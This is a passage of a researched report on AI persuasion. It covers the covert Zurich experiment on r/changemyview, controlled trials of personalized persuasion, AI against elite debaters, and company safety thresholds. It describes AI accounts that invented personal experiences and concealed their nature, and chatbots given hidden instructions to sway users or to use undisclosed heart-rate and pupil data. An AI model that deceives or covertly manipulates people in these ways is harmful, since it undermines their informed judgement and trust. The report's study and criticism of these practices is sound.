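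The accounts also posted false claims about personal experience, such as having seen residents suffer while working in a shelter. Some of the AI's success may have come from such claims, which an honest member without that experience could not make. The draft doesn't separate replies with invented identities from those without.

The Reddit result is weak and adds little to the evidence on superhuman persuasion. Given the controlled comparison by Hackenburg and colleagues, though, that weakness is no reason to think that humans are better persuaders.

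It was also unusually easy to start an argument on the forum, because everyone who posted had invited others to argue with them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested hidden persuasion in more ordinary conditions. The researchers recruited 3,160 people to use a general-purpose chatbot, and for some of them the chatbot argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the topic came up naturally. After five weeks, the topic had come up for only a third of this group. The researchers then added economic news and conversation starters to the platform, which raised the share to 60%.

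Eight weeks of this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation, which another group had at the end of the study, moved them by 0.36. The AI accounts on r/changemyview never had to wait for a chance to persuade someone, so their success rate can't be applied to everyday chatbot use.

### The reaction, and what became of the paper

The University of Zurich's ethics committee had seen the plan in advance. Swissinfo reports that the Reddit experiment was one of four planned tests and the only one to involve AI bots. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging". Its advice, which was not legally binding, was that the researchers should justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

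The researchers contacted the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told members on 26 April. In their announcement, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the moderators pointed out that the forum bans undisclosed AI content and wrote that they would have refused permission. They also objected that the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" in the approved plan to personalized ones without going back to the committee. They filed a complaint and asked the university to prevent publication.

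The university first replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. It also said that suppressing the project would be disproportionate, because the work "yields important insights" and carried minimal risks. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, calling the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried about the forum, because its members might no longer trust that they were talking to people.

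Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the accounts and said it was preparing formal legal demands. Within days, the university said that the researchers had decided not to publish, and it promised a stricter review process. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers also apologized and permanently stopped using the data. They withdrew public access to the draft, but Retraction Watch had kept a copy.

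The researchers argued in their defence that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them, so a study with informed consent could not show how well a covert campaign would work. This argument has some merit, but Velez and colleagues tested hidden persuasion on people who had signed up for a study, and the moderators noted that OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions to test its models without approaching any members.

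### Four things that members were not told

Requiring labels on AI-written posts is a form of identity disclosure, which means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system or AI-made content. Members of r/changemyview lacked three other pieces of information.

| What the researchers concealed | Would an AI label have revealed it? | What a fuller notice could have told the poster |
|---|---|---|
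| The writer was a machine | Yes | An AI system wrote this reply |
| The machine had an aim | No | The system is trying to win a delta from you, whichever side you take |
| It had profiled the poster (personalized condition only) | No | The system inferred your age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from your last 100 posts and comments |
| Who ran it | No | Researchers at the University of Zurich are running this account as an experiment |

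An AI label would have done more than the first row suggests, because it would also have exposed the invented identities: few people would accept a survivor's testimony from an account marked as AI.

Users of the forum expect replies to challenge their views, so they would have learned nothing new from a notice that merely announced an attempt to persuade. They did not know that the writer held no view of its own and was there to test what persuaded people. Intent disclosure, which covers what a system is trying to persuade people of and by what method, would have to be fairly specific to be useful in such a setting.

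The profiling was the hardest thing for a poster to detect. A reply that appealed to a parent's worries could be based on a profile or on a stranger's lucky guess. Posters could have been sure only with targeting disclosure, in which a deployer tells people what data or inferences it used to select or shape a message. Naming the deployer is a separate matter. Members eventually learned which university was responsible, but it declined to identify the researchers or even their department.

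Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that platforms can't rely on disclosure rules alone and that independent auditors should examine how AI systems establish their credibility. The invented experiences in the comments support this conclusion, but the evidence on profiling is weaker. They report that 46.1% of comments targeted an identity, yet their examples include passing references to "teenagers" and "American tourists", which may not describe the person addressed. The archive also doesn't show which comments came from the personalized condition.

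In Velez and colleagues' experiment, participants knew they were using an AI system, but its instruction to argue about basic income was concealed from them. They would have learned nothing new from an AI label.

An AI label would have told people something important, but the forum already required one and the researchers deliberately broke that rule. Reddit hid 21 of the 34 accounts without knowing about the experiment. According to the draft, no member ever voiced suspicion that AI had written the comments that got through.

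## Trials of whether tailoring adds persuasive power

The Zurich experiment was too small to show whether personalization made the AI replies more persuasive. Other researchers have run larger controlled trials, some before that experiment and some after, that help to show whether a psychological profile makes an AI system more persuasive.

### How to isolate the effect of a profile

To measure how much a profile adds to persuasion, a researcher needs two messages that differ only in whether the profile was used. The same AI system should write both, at the same length and with the same instruction to be persuasive. The profile's contribution is the effect of the tailored message minus the effect of the generic one. Many trials make a different comparison, which tends to produce a larger estimate.

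Suppose a council wants support for a new bus lane. Researchers show different messages to different groups of residents, then compare each group's support, on a 0–100 scale, with that of a group that read no message. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Message | Average shift in support |
|---|---|
| AI, tailored to the reader | 7 points |
| AI, generic | 6 points |
| AI, tailored to a different kind of reader | 3 points |
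| Human, generic | 4 points |

The profile adds 1 point over the generic message (7 − 6). Researchers who compared matched messages with mismatched ones would report 4 points (7 − 3), mostly because the mismatched message put people off. For example, a shy reader may dislike a message about chatting with neighbours on the bus. The generic message is the right baseline because a council without profiles would send it to everyone.

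Researchers who compared the tailored AI message with the human one would report a 3-point difference (7 − 4), but 2 of those points come from the AI system writing better than the human, with or without the profile.

Mismatched messages are still a useful additional check. If they persuade people as well as matched ones do, an accurate profile adds no persuasive power.

### Adverts written for a personality

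Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, used OpenAI's language models to write messages for particular personalities, values and political views. They tested these on 1,788 people in seven small studies. In the first study, 120 people compared pairs of iPhone adverts. The model had written one advert in a pair for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and the other for someone "reserved and quiet". More extraverted people tended to prefer the advert written for extraverts, with a standardized effect of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.63). The researchers found similar effects for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness.

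Most of the seven studies used some version of this comparison between matched and mismatched messages. The researchers tested 33 effects, of which 20 were statistically significant. They acknowledge that they can't say whether matching made messages more persuasive or mismatching made them less so. The first study in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* has the same limitation, because it had no generic baseline. It measured how closely real political adverts matched the openness of 440 readers, and then of another 804.

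Only the last study by Matz and colleagues compared tailored adverts with generic ones. They invited back 297 people who had taken a personality test six to nine months earlier. ChatGPT wrote each person an advert for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike sneakers, based on that person's most extreme trait. Everyone also saw a generic advert for each product.

Among the first adverts people saw, the tailored Rome advert scored 0.43 points higher than the generic one on a 7-point scale of effectiveness. People who saw it said they would pay $117 more for the trip, although the confidence interval only just excluded zero. When the researchers compared each person's ratings of the two Rome adverts, the differences shrank to 0.24 points and $58. None of the differences for the sneakers were significant.

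The generic Rome adverts may not have been as good as the tailored ones, even apart from the tailoring. In the published examples, the generic advert has about 70 words and the three tailored ones have between 90 and 120, so the tailored adverts had more room to make Rome sound appealing. Participants rated how persuasive they found an advert and said how much they would spend, which is weaker evidence than a purchase.

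*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), a later paper, compared adverts written by AI with adverts written by humans. In the first study, 400 people chose between adverts tailored to people high in openness or neuroticism. They chose the AI advert 51.1% of the time, which was no better than chance. In the second study, 800 people chose between adverts based on general principles, such as authority and scarcity, rather than a personality profile. They chose the AI advert 59.1% of the time. The AI system's advantage was therefore clearer without personality tailoring, but the two studies used different kinds of adverts, so the gap between them may not be due to tailoring.

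### GPT-4 as a debating opponent

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) report the most striking figure in favour of tailoring, in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They recruited 900 people in the United States for ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4, and rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after.

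Half of the opponents received six facts about the person they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these facts to choose more convincing arguments. The table compares each kind of opponent with a human who did not have these facts.

| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement with the opponent | 95% confidence interval |
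|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An 81.2% increase in the odds would raise a 50% chance to about 64%, so it doesn't mean that GPT-4 persuaded 81% more people.

The 81.2% figure compares a tailored AI system with an untailored human, so it combines the effect of the profile with the effect of using GPT-4. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the profile isolates the profile's effect. The odds were about 49% higher with the profile (1.812 divided by 1.219). The difference was only narrowly significant (p = 0.04, meaning a difference at least this large would arise about one time in 25 if the profile had no effect).

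Later research has sometimes misread this result. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) presents the 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data, and as evidence of a consensus that personalization is decisive. Its own trial used only personalized persuasive texts, so it could not test whether personalization made them more persuasive.

The debates are still the best evidence in this group that even a few demographic facts can help an AI system persuade. But the format may have favoured tailoring, because Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage. A system that can present only a few facts may gain more from choosing the right ones. The researchers found no clear difference in writing style between tailored and untailored GPT-4, and they suspect that the tailored version was more persuasive because it raised different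 issues.

### Larger political trials

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no benefit from tailoring in a trial of 8,587 participants in the United States. Each person in the main groups read one message of about 200 words, written by GPT-4 to argue for one of four political positions.

The researchers collected ten facts about each person, including age, religion, occupation and political party. GPT-4 wrote some messages using one to nine of these facts, some using false facts, and some using none. The table gives the effects in percentage points, compared with people who read no message.

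| Issue | Tailored | Generic | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

Comparing a tailored message only with a wrongly tailored one can mislead, as the NATO messages show. The tailored message beat the wrongly tailored one by 4.7 points but did 2.8 points worse than the generic one. Across all four issues, the tailored messages did 1.4 points worse than the generic ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

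Giving GPT-4 more facts didn't significantly increase the effect either. Each additional fact raised it by 0.13 points on average. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have relied on stereotypes, for instance by treating all Democrats as if they held the same views. It is also possible that the best arguments for these positions are much the same for everyone.

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who worked on the Rome advert study, objected that simple demographic facts were a poor test of personalization. They argued that personality and moral values would work better. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that their result didn't rule this out. But they pointed out that party, race, age and gender strongly influence political attitudes and are the facts real campaigns can obtain.

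*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from two American studies. Neither customized nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

The largest trial gave the AI systems more than demographic data. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in Britain talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They tried three methods of personalization:

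- **Prompting.** The model received the participant's initial rating of the issue and a written explanation of it.
- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers trained models on earlier persuasive conversations, together with those participants' ratings, explanations and nine demographic and political facts.
- **Choosing replies.** A second model used all of this information to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive.

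Personalization added 0.43 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalizing added more than 1 point. The sample was large enough to distinguish this small average effect from zero. The average persuasive conversation in the trial moved people by 9.4 points, and personalization accounted for less than a twentieth of that.

Other changes made much more difference.

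| Change | Added effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message from it | 3.60 |
| Open-source models: a second model chooses the most persuasive replies | 2.32 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of a basic instruction to persuade | 2.29 (95% interval 1.84 to 2.75) |
| A model trained with ten times as much computing power | 1.59 (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13) |
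| Personalization | 0.43 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) |

Post-training, the training developers give a model after it has learned to predict text, also had a large effect. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.50 points apart. Having a second model choose the replies added an average of 0.63 points for the most advanced models, much less than for the open-source ones.

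Some of the results count against the idea that psychological insight makes AI systems persuasive. The researchers told models to use moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, or deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's own experiences. Both did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. The instruction to use facts worked best, but it lowered the newer GPT-4o's accuracy, from 78% of claims with other instructions to 62%.

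But the generic chatbots in this trial could still respond to what people told them, since conversations lasted seven turns on average. The 0.43 points therefore measure the benefit of having a profile before the conversation starts, and exclude any benefit from what a system learns during it.

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) summarizes political experiments by Lin and colleagues that also show why the baseline matters. In the first three, every chatbot had information about the participant's preferences, and a later analysis ranked personalization as the most effective strategy. Lin and colleagues then added a group without personalized answers in a fourth experiment and found no significant difference.

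### Matching a person's background, values and style

Political opinions may be unusually hard to change with tailored messages, because people have often heard the arguments before. Yazan and colleagues therefore invented an issue on which nobody could already have an opinion. Their 407 participants read that experts wanted a fictional city to set aside money for the risks of a flood barrier. A chatbot based on GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts, using the same arguments with everyone.

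For some participants, the chatbot explained its arguments with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies. Its tone was either neutral or warm, with praise and emojis. The neutral chatbot without personal analogies reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding only analogies or only warmth made the chatbot less persuasive, but with both it was about as persuasive as with neither. In all conditions, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

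The tailoring may have seemed forced because the chatbot announced that it was drawing on the participant's background. The analogies also gave people no new reason to change their minds. Knowing that someone is a nurse, for example, may help a chatbot explain flood risk, but it doesn't strengthen the case against the budget.

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, found a much larger effect when the profile had more to do with the decision. They asked 240 people to rank three anonymized pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI system, and rank them again. The researchers had assigned the system a ranking to argue for, regardless of what the person had chosen. They tested two kinds of personalization separately:

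- **Style.** The system matched its way of communicating to the participant's personality.
- **Context.** It framed its arguments to fit the participant's demographic details and values.

The recommendation, evidence and order of arguments stayed the same. Matching the style had no reliable effect on the rankings. With context, the share of people who reconsidered their ranking rose from 35.0% to 59.2%, and the odds of moving further toward the system's ranking roughly doubled (odds ratio 2.04, 95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38).

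Rahman and colleagues' result is one of the strongest in favour of tailoring, because they compared the same arguments with and without it. It may not apply to people's firmer beliefs, since the stocks were about equally good and participants had little reason to insist on their first choice. The study also combined demographic details with values, so the result doesn't show which of the two mattered.

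This system used participants' values to promote a recommendation that the researchers had already chosen, whereas a good financial adviser should use a client's values to decide what to recommend. Participants noticed the personalization and felt more influenced, but they didn't rate the system as more correct or more trustworthy. A company that relied on customer ratings could therefore miss a substantial change in what its customers decided.

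Evidence on charitable giving is more mixed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) let people divide a 10-cent bonus between themselves and cancer charities after reading short appeals written by humans or GPT-4.5. The appeals were generic, tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, or falsely tailored. In the first experiment, with 658 people, the researchers found a penalty for false tailoring but no gain from accurate tailoring. In the second, with 642, they found a gain from accurate tailoring. Without the generic appeals, the two results would have looked much the same.

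### Assistants that remember

Most of these profiles came from a short questionnaire, but many commercial chatbots build theirs from earlier conversations. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, compared the two approaches. For five days, 992 people talked to an AI system about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. For one group, the system remembered earlier conversations. For a second, it had a summary of a detailed survey about each participant, and for a third, it had no personal information.

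Over the five days, people changed their views of how competent and useful the system was and how close they felt to it, mainly because they kept using it. Personalization affected these views less, although it did affect how people sought advice and shared information. The trial didn't test whether the system could persuade people of a chosen position, so it can't show whether memory makes an AI system more persuasive. It does suggest that a trial of a long-term companion needs a comparison group that uses a non-personalized chatbot for just as long. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the effects of familiarity for those of personalization.

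### Heart rate and pupil size

A persuader could also use signals that people don't choose to give. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 24 people, who wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with a chatbot, based on GPT-4 Turbo, that argued against opinions they held.

In two of the four conversations, the chatbot received data on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size varied during each turn. Its instructions were to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and not mention the signals. Participants had one conversation with this hidden sensing and one without it before the researchers told them about the sensing.

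People rated the chatbot with hidden sensing 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the one without it 2.33, a difference of 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). Across all four conversations, sensing also moved people's opinions 0.57 points further toward the chatbot's side on a 7-point scale (0.06 to 1.07). That would be about 9.5 points on a 0–100 scale, with an interval from 1 to 18, so the true effect could be very large or negligible.

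The main weakness is that the researchers switched on the sensor data and the instructions to adapt to people's emotions at the same time. In an earlier check, four judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in 99.6% of cases when the chatbot had both, and in 15.1% when it had only the instructions. The data therefore changed what the chatbot wrote, but the researchers didn't test whether the instructions alone, or invented sensor readings, would have been as persuasive.

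The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the data (about 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% without the data), so part of the effect could have come from a more assertive style. The researchers didn't test whether the chatbot had identified anyone's emotions correctly.

Wei and colleagues recruited their participants through a university and measured persuasiveness with a single question. The advantage in ratings shrank to 0.33 points after they told participants about the sensing, but they always did this halfway through, when people may have been getting tired or used to the chatbot. The result justifies a larger trial, but it isn't strong evidence that using bodily signals makes AI systems more persuasive.

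### How far a definition can rest on a profile

The evidence that tailoring doesn't add persuasive power is strongest for political messages tailored with demographic data. Such data reveal little about a person's psychology, since two women of the same age, job and party may have very different fears and values. The failure of demographic tailoring therefore doesn't show that tailoring to a detailed psychological profile would fail too.

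The trial by Hackenburg and colleagues weakens this defence of tailoring, because their models also had participants' views on the issue and their reasons for holding them. But a few sentences about a policy don't reveal that someone is lonely, in debt or easily shamed. None of these trials compared a persuader that had months of someone's private conversations with an equally good generic one, and the effect of such detailed personal information remains largely untested.

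The averages may also hide larger effects on some people. Hackenburg and Margetts found that tailored messages were significantly more persuasive for people aged 46 or older than for younger people. In the stock trial, an exploratory analysis suggested that people with less investment expertise were easier to influence. Few of the researchers tried to exploit people's weaknesses. Matz and colleagues, for example, left neuroticism, the trait most closely linked to anxiety, out of their tailored adverts.

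A regulator could still define profile-tuned persuasion by whether a system uses a profile, since the regulator could check the system's instructions and the data it receives. Also requiring proof that the profile made the system more persuasive would make the definition very hard to apply. If people's answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, a simple trial would need roughly 50,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.43 points. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would reduce this number, but few regulators could run such a trial for every chatbot.

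The definition would also have to cover inferences, not just particular types of data. A rule that listed age, gender and party would cover the messages that gained nothing from tailoring in 2024 but miss a chatbot that inferred stress from someone's pupils. But a rule that covered every inference would include a tutor that noticed a student was confused. The stock trial suggests one way to narrow the rule, which is to cover only systems that use what they infer to promote a conclusion the deployer has already chosen.

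Tailoring added little persuasive power in the largest trials. A regulator who wanted to restrict the use of profiles would therefore need other reasons, such as protecting privacy or preventing the hidden exploitation of a person's weakness.

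## AI against champion debaters, and the tests of superhuman persuasion

If tailoring adds little, a regulator could instead define super-persuasion by its strength and restrict any AI system that persuades people better than a fixed standard. OpenAI and Google have both written such standards for their own models. But the same model can look superhuman in one experiment and weak in another, so a standard's usefulness depends on the test used to apply it.

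### OpenAI's four levels of persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023) listed persuasion as one of four catastrophic risks to track, alongside cyberattacks, autonomous models, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI would grade each model from low to critical. It would release a model only if its grade was medium or below after safeguards, and would stop developing one that stayed at critical.

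| Level | How persuasive the model's content is | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like "reading a low-quality article" | Such articles are common and have little impact |
| Medium | Like "typical human-written content", for example a newspaper opinion piece or a chat with a randomly chosen person | Campaigns and scammers would gain a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
| High | Like "a country-wide change agent" | The model could dramatically affect elections |
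| Critical | Able to "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" contrary to their "natural interest" | This would be a "superhuman persuasive threat" |

Only the two lower levels are easy to test, because researchers can find a bad article or a random person to compare with a model. OpenAI didn't explain what a country-wide change agent was, and nobody could recruit a group of them for an experiment. The critical level has no human comparison. A model could beat every debater alive and still fail to talk most people into acting against their own interests, so it would be superhuman in the ordinary sense without reaching the level OpenAI called superhuman. OpenAI described its thresholds as speculative.

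A useful idea in the medium level is that a model can be dangerous without being more persuasive than people. A one-to-one conversation normally takes someone's time, but a model can hold a very large number of them at almost no cost.

OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (beyond what people could do with the tools of 2021), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm counts as severe if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria but did not go through them one by one. It added that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

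Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead rely on its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and on monitoring for violations after release. Under its old rules, the company would have held back a model that was too persuasive. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that persuasion partly needs a response from society, but thought this was no excuse for OpenAI to stop tracking it.

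OpenAI has a reasonable case on the last criterion, because people who change their minds can usually change them back, though an election is harder to undo. OpenAI was still using the framework in August 2026, when its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) applied it to a forthcoming model called Astra.

### Google, the European code and a proposed ban

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in September 2025, and Google kept it in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published the following April. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" during conversations, and one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale as a result. Google compares this harm with what would occur in a world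 without generative AI.

This threshold is usefully based on consequences, but it doesn't quantify "substantially" or list the high-stakes contexts. Google labels the level exploratory and warns that it may change a great deal. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the framework more broadly for still relying on the company's internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

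Version 3.1 also added lower tiers for significant but not severe harm from weapons and from models escaping human control, but none for manipulation. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Google's Gemini models also write copy for its advertising product AI Max. A model that talked many customers into poor purchases could do a lot of damage while staying well below Google's threshold.

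The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, also lists harmful manipulation as a risk. It defines this as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting, aimed at large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. The code gives particular weight to long conversations and to influence that people can't reasonably detect. The definition therefore covers both senses of super-persuasion, but each company decides what level of capability is too high.

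In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, called for a ban on AI systems capable of superhuman persuasion. Its proposal set no threshold, so a developer whose model beat trained debaters by a few points in an experiment could not tell whether the model would be banned.

### How the researchers matched AI against experts

In the strongest test so far, a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems beat elite debaters. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, worked with academics on the study, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026.

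In the first three experiments, the researchers paired each participant at random with a persuader, who argued by text message for one of ten British policy proposals. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The AI systems included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, all instructed to persuade by giving information.

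The researchers made an unusual effort to find and motivate good human persuaders. They ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 members of the public and kept roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten proposals by vote, had three weeks' notice, and did about eight hours of paid research. Prizes went up to £1,000, and the debaters earned more per conversation if they came closer to the AI's results. The researchers also hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

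| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans, in percentage points | AI's lead over them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead over the debaters had a 95% confidence interval of 3.1 to 6.1 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The AI led on all ten proposals. The researchers also estimated a separate effect for every human in the first two experiments, and none exceeded the AI's, so the averages don't seem to hide a few exceptionally persuasive people. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of humans.

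Forty-three debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their results improved by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. When the researchers compared each group with the AI systems from its own experiment, the gap fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after it.

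The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Eighteen canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more, which is more than three times the canvassers' effect. The stakes were tiny, however, and the researchers warn that the result may not apply to large or regular donations.

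*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven older studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans (0.02 standard deviations), though individual results varied widely. Its search for studies ended in May 2025, and most of the studies used versions of GPT-3 or GPT-4, often to write a single message without a conversation. Newer models and longer exchanges could both help explain why Hackenburg and colleagues found such a clear lead.

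### Why the AI won

The best evidence about the mechanism comes from AI systems that the researchers held to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The estimated difference between the restricted systems and coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

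The AI's eloquence, patience and any insight it had into people were therefore not enough to beat the best-prepared humans unless it could also write more. The researchers changed length and speed together, so they can't say which mattered more. Their software also stopped people from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for an answer. A campaign worker with prepared paragraphs might reduce some of the AI's advantage.

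Longer messages have room for more claims. An automated system counted about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation from the unrestricted AI and about 12 from the restricted version. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. When the researchers restricted the AI, participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, and their sense of being understood fell by about 7.

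The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of between four and five. They did as well as a restricted AI that made 12. Additional claims may bring rapidly diminishing returns, or the debaters may have chosen better ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer several reasons why making more claims might persuade people. Each claim might add a little, or a long list might look like a strong case. A persuader who makes more claims may also be more likely to hit on the one that matters to a particular listener. If so, an AI system that can make 37 claims needs a psychological profile less, which would fit the small effect of tailoring in the largest trials.

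Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people's suspicion that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). El-Sayed and colleagues would classify giving someone relevant facts as rational persuasion, and misleading them as manipulation. A rapid stream of claims that nobody could check in 14 minutes may contain both, and the recipient can't tell them apart.

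### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

In their eight-week experiment with 3,160 people, Velez and colleagues tested a chatbot that argued about universal basic income when the subject came up. A company that secretly wanted to change its users' minds could use this method, but it could not sit them down for a debate.

The researchers built a working assistant with web search and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks before the experiment so that they would come to know and trust it. The researchers then randomly divided them into three groups. One kept the ordinary chatbot. A second got a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the person's own view of basic income, at most once in a relevant session. The third used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

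The hidden persuasion had a small effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. The confidence interval for the hidden persuasion's effect just touched zero. The researchers also asked about a basic income of $1,500 a month and treated the answers as votes in an imaginary referendum. The hidden persuasion shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point, which was not statistically significant, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

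Part of the reason is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. Velez and colleagues had picked the topic partly because it is easy to bring into a chat about jobs or money. Conversations about abortion made up 0.04% of the total.

The rarity of persuasive arguments explains only some of the gap, though. Being in the hidden-persuasion group raised a person's chance of receiving at least one such argument by 51 percentage points. If those arguments had worked as well as the open conversation, which had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, the average effect would have been about 0.18 (0.36 × 0.51). The actual average was less than a fifth of that. Velez and colleagues estimate that hidden persuasion moved the people it reached by 0.068 standard deviations.

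The hidden arguments were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that mentioned basic income, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the open debate. This fits the finding of Hackenburg and colleagues that an AI system loses its lead when it can't write at length. But people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received over twice as many persuasive conversations as those who gave it the fewest, and they were no more persuaded, so repetition apparently didn't make up for the weakness of the arguments.

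The comparison exaggerates the difference because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some of the hidden arguments were weeks old by the final survey. In an analysis the researchers added later, the effect on people reached was 0.14 among those who had given the chatbot an opening in the last 24 hours. This group was not random, so the figure is only suggestive, but it is about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect and twice the overall estimate.

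Even with this restrained approach, people in the hidden-persuasion group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to argue more openly to have much effect, which would make the persuasion easier for users and outside auditors to notice. However, they changed only the chatbot's instructions and did not test training a model to be more persuasive, which a company could also do.

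### How a strong effect shrinks

A persuasive chatbot's average effect on a population is the share of people who talk to it multiplied by its average effect on those people. If a campaign offers all 100,000 voters in a city a chat with its AI system before a referendum, the average effect on those voters depends on how many accept as well as how much the chat sways them.

1. Two per cent of voters accept, so 2,000 people have the conversation.
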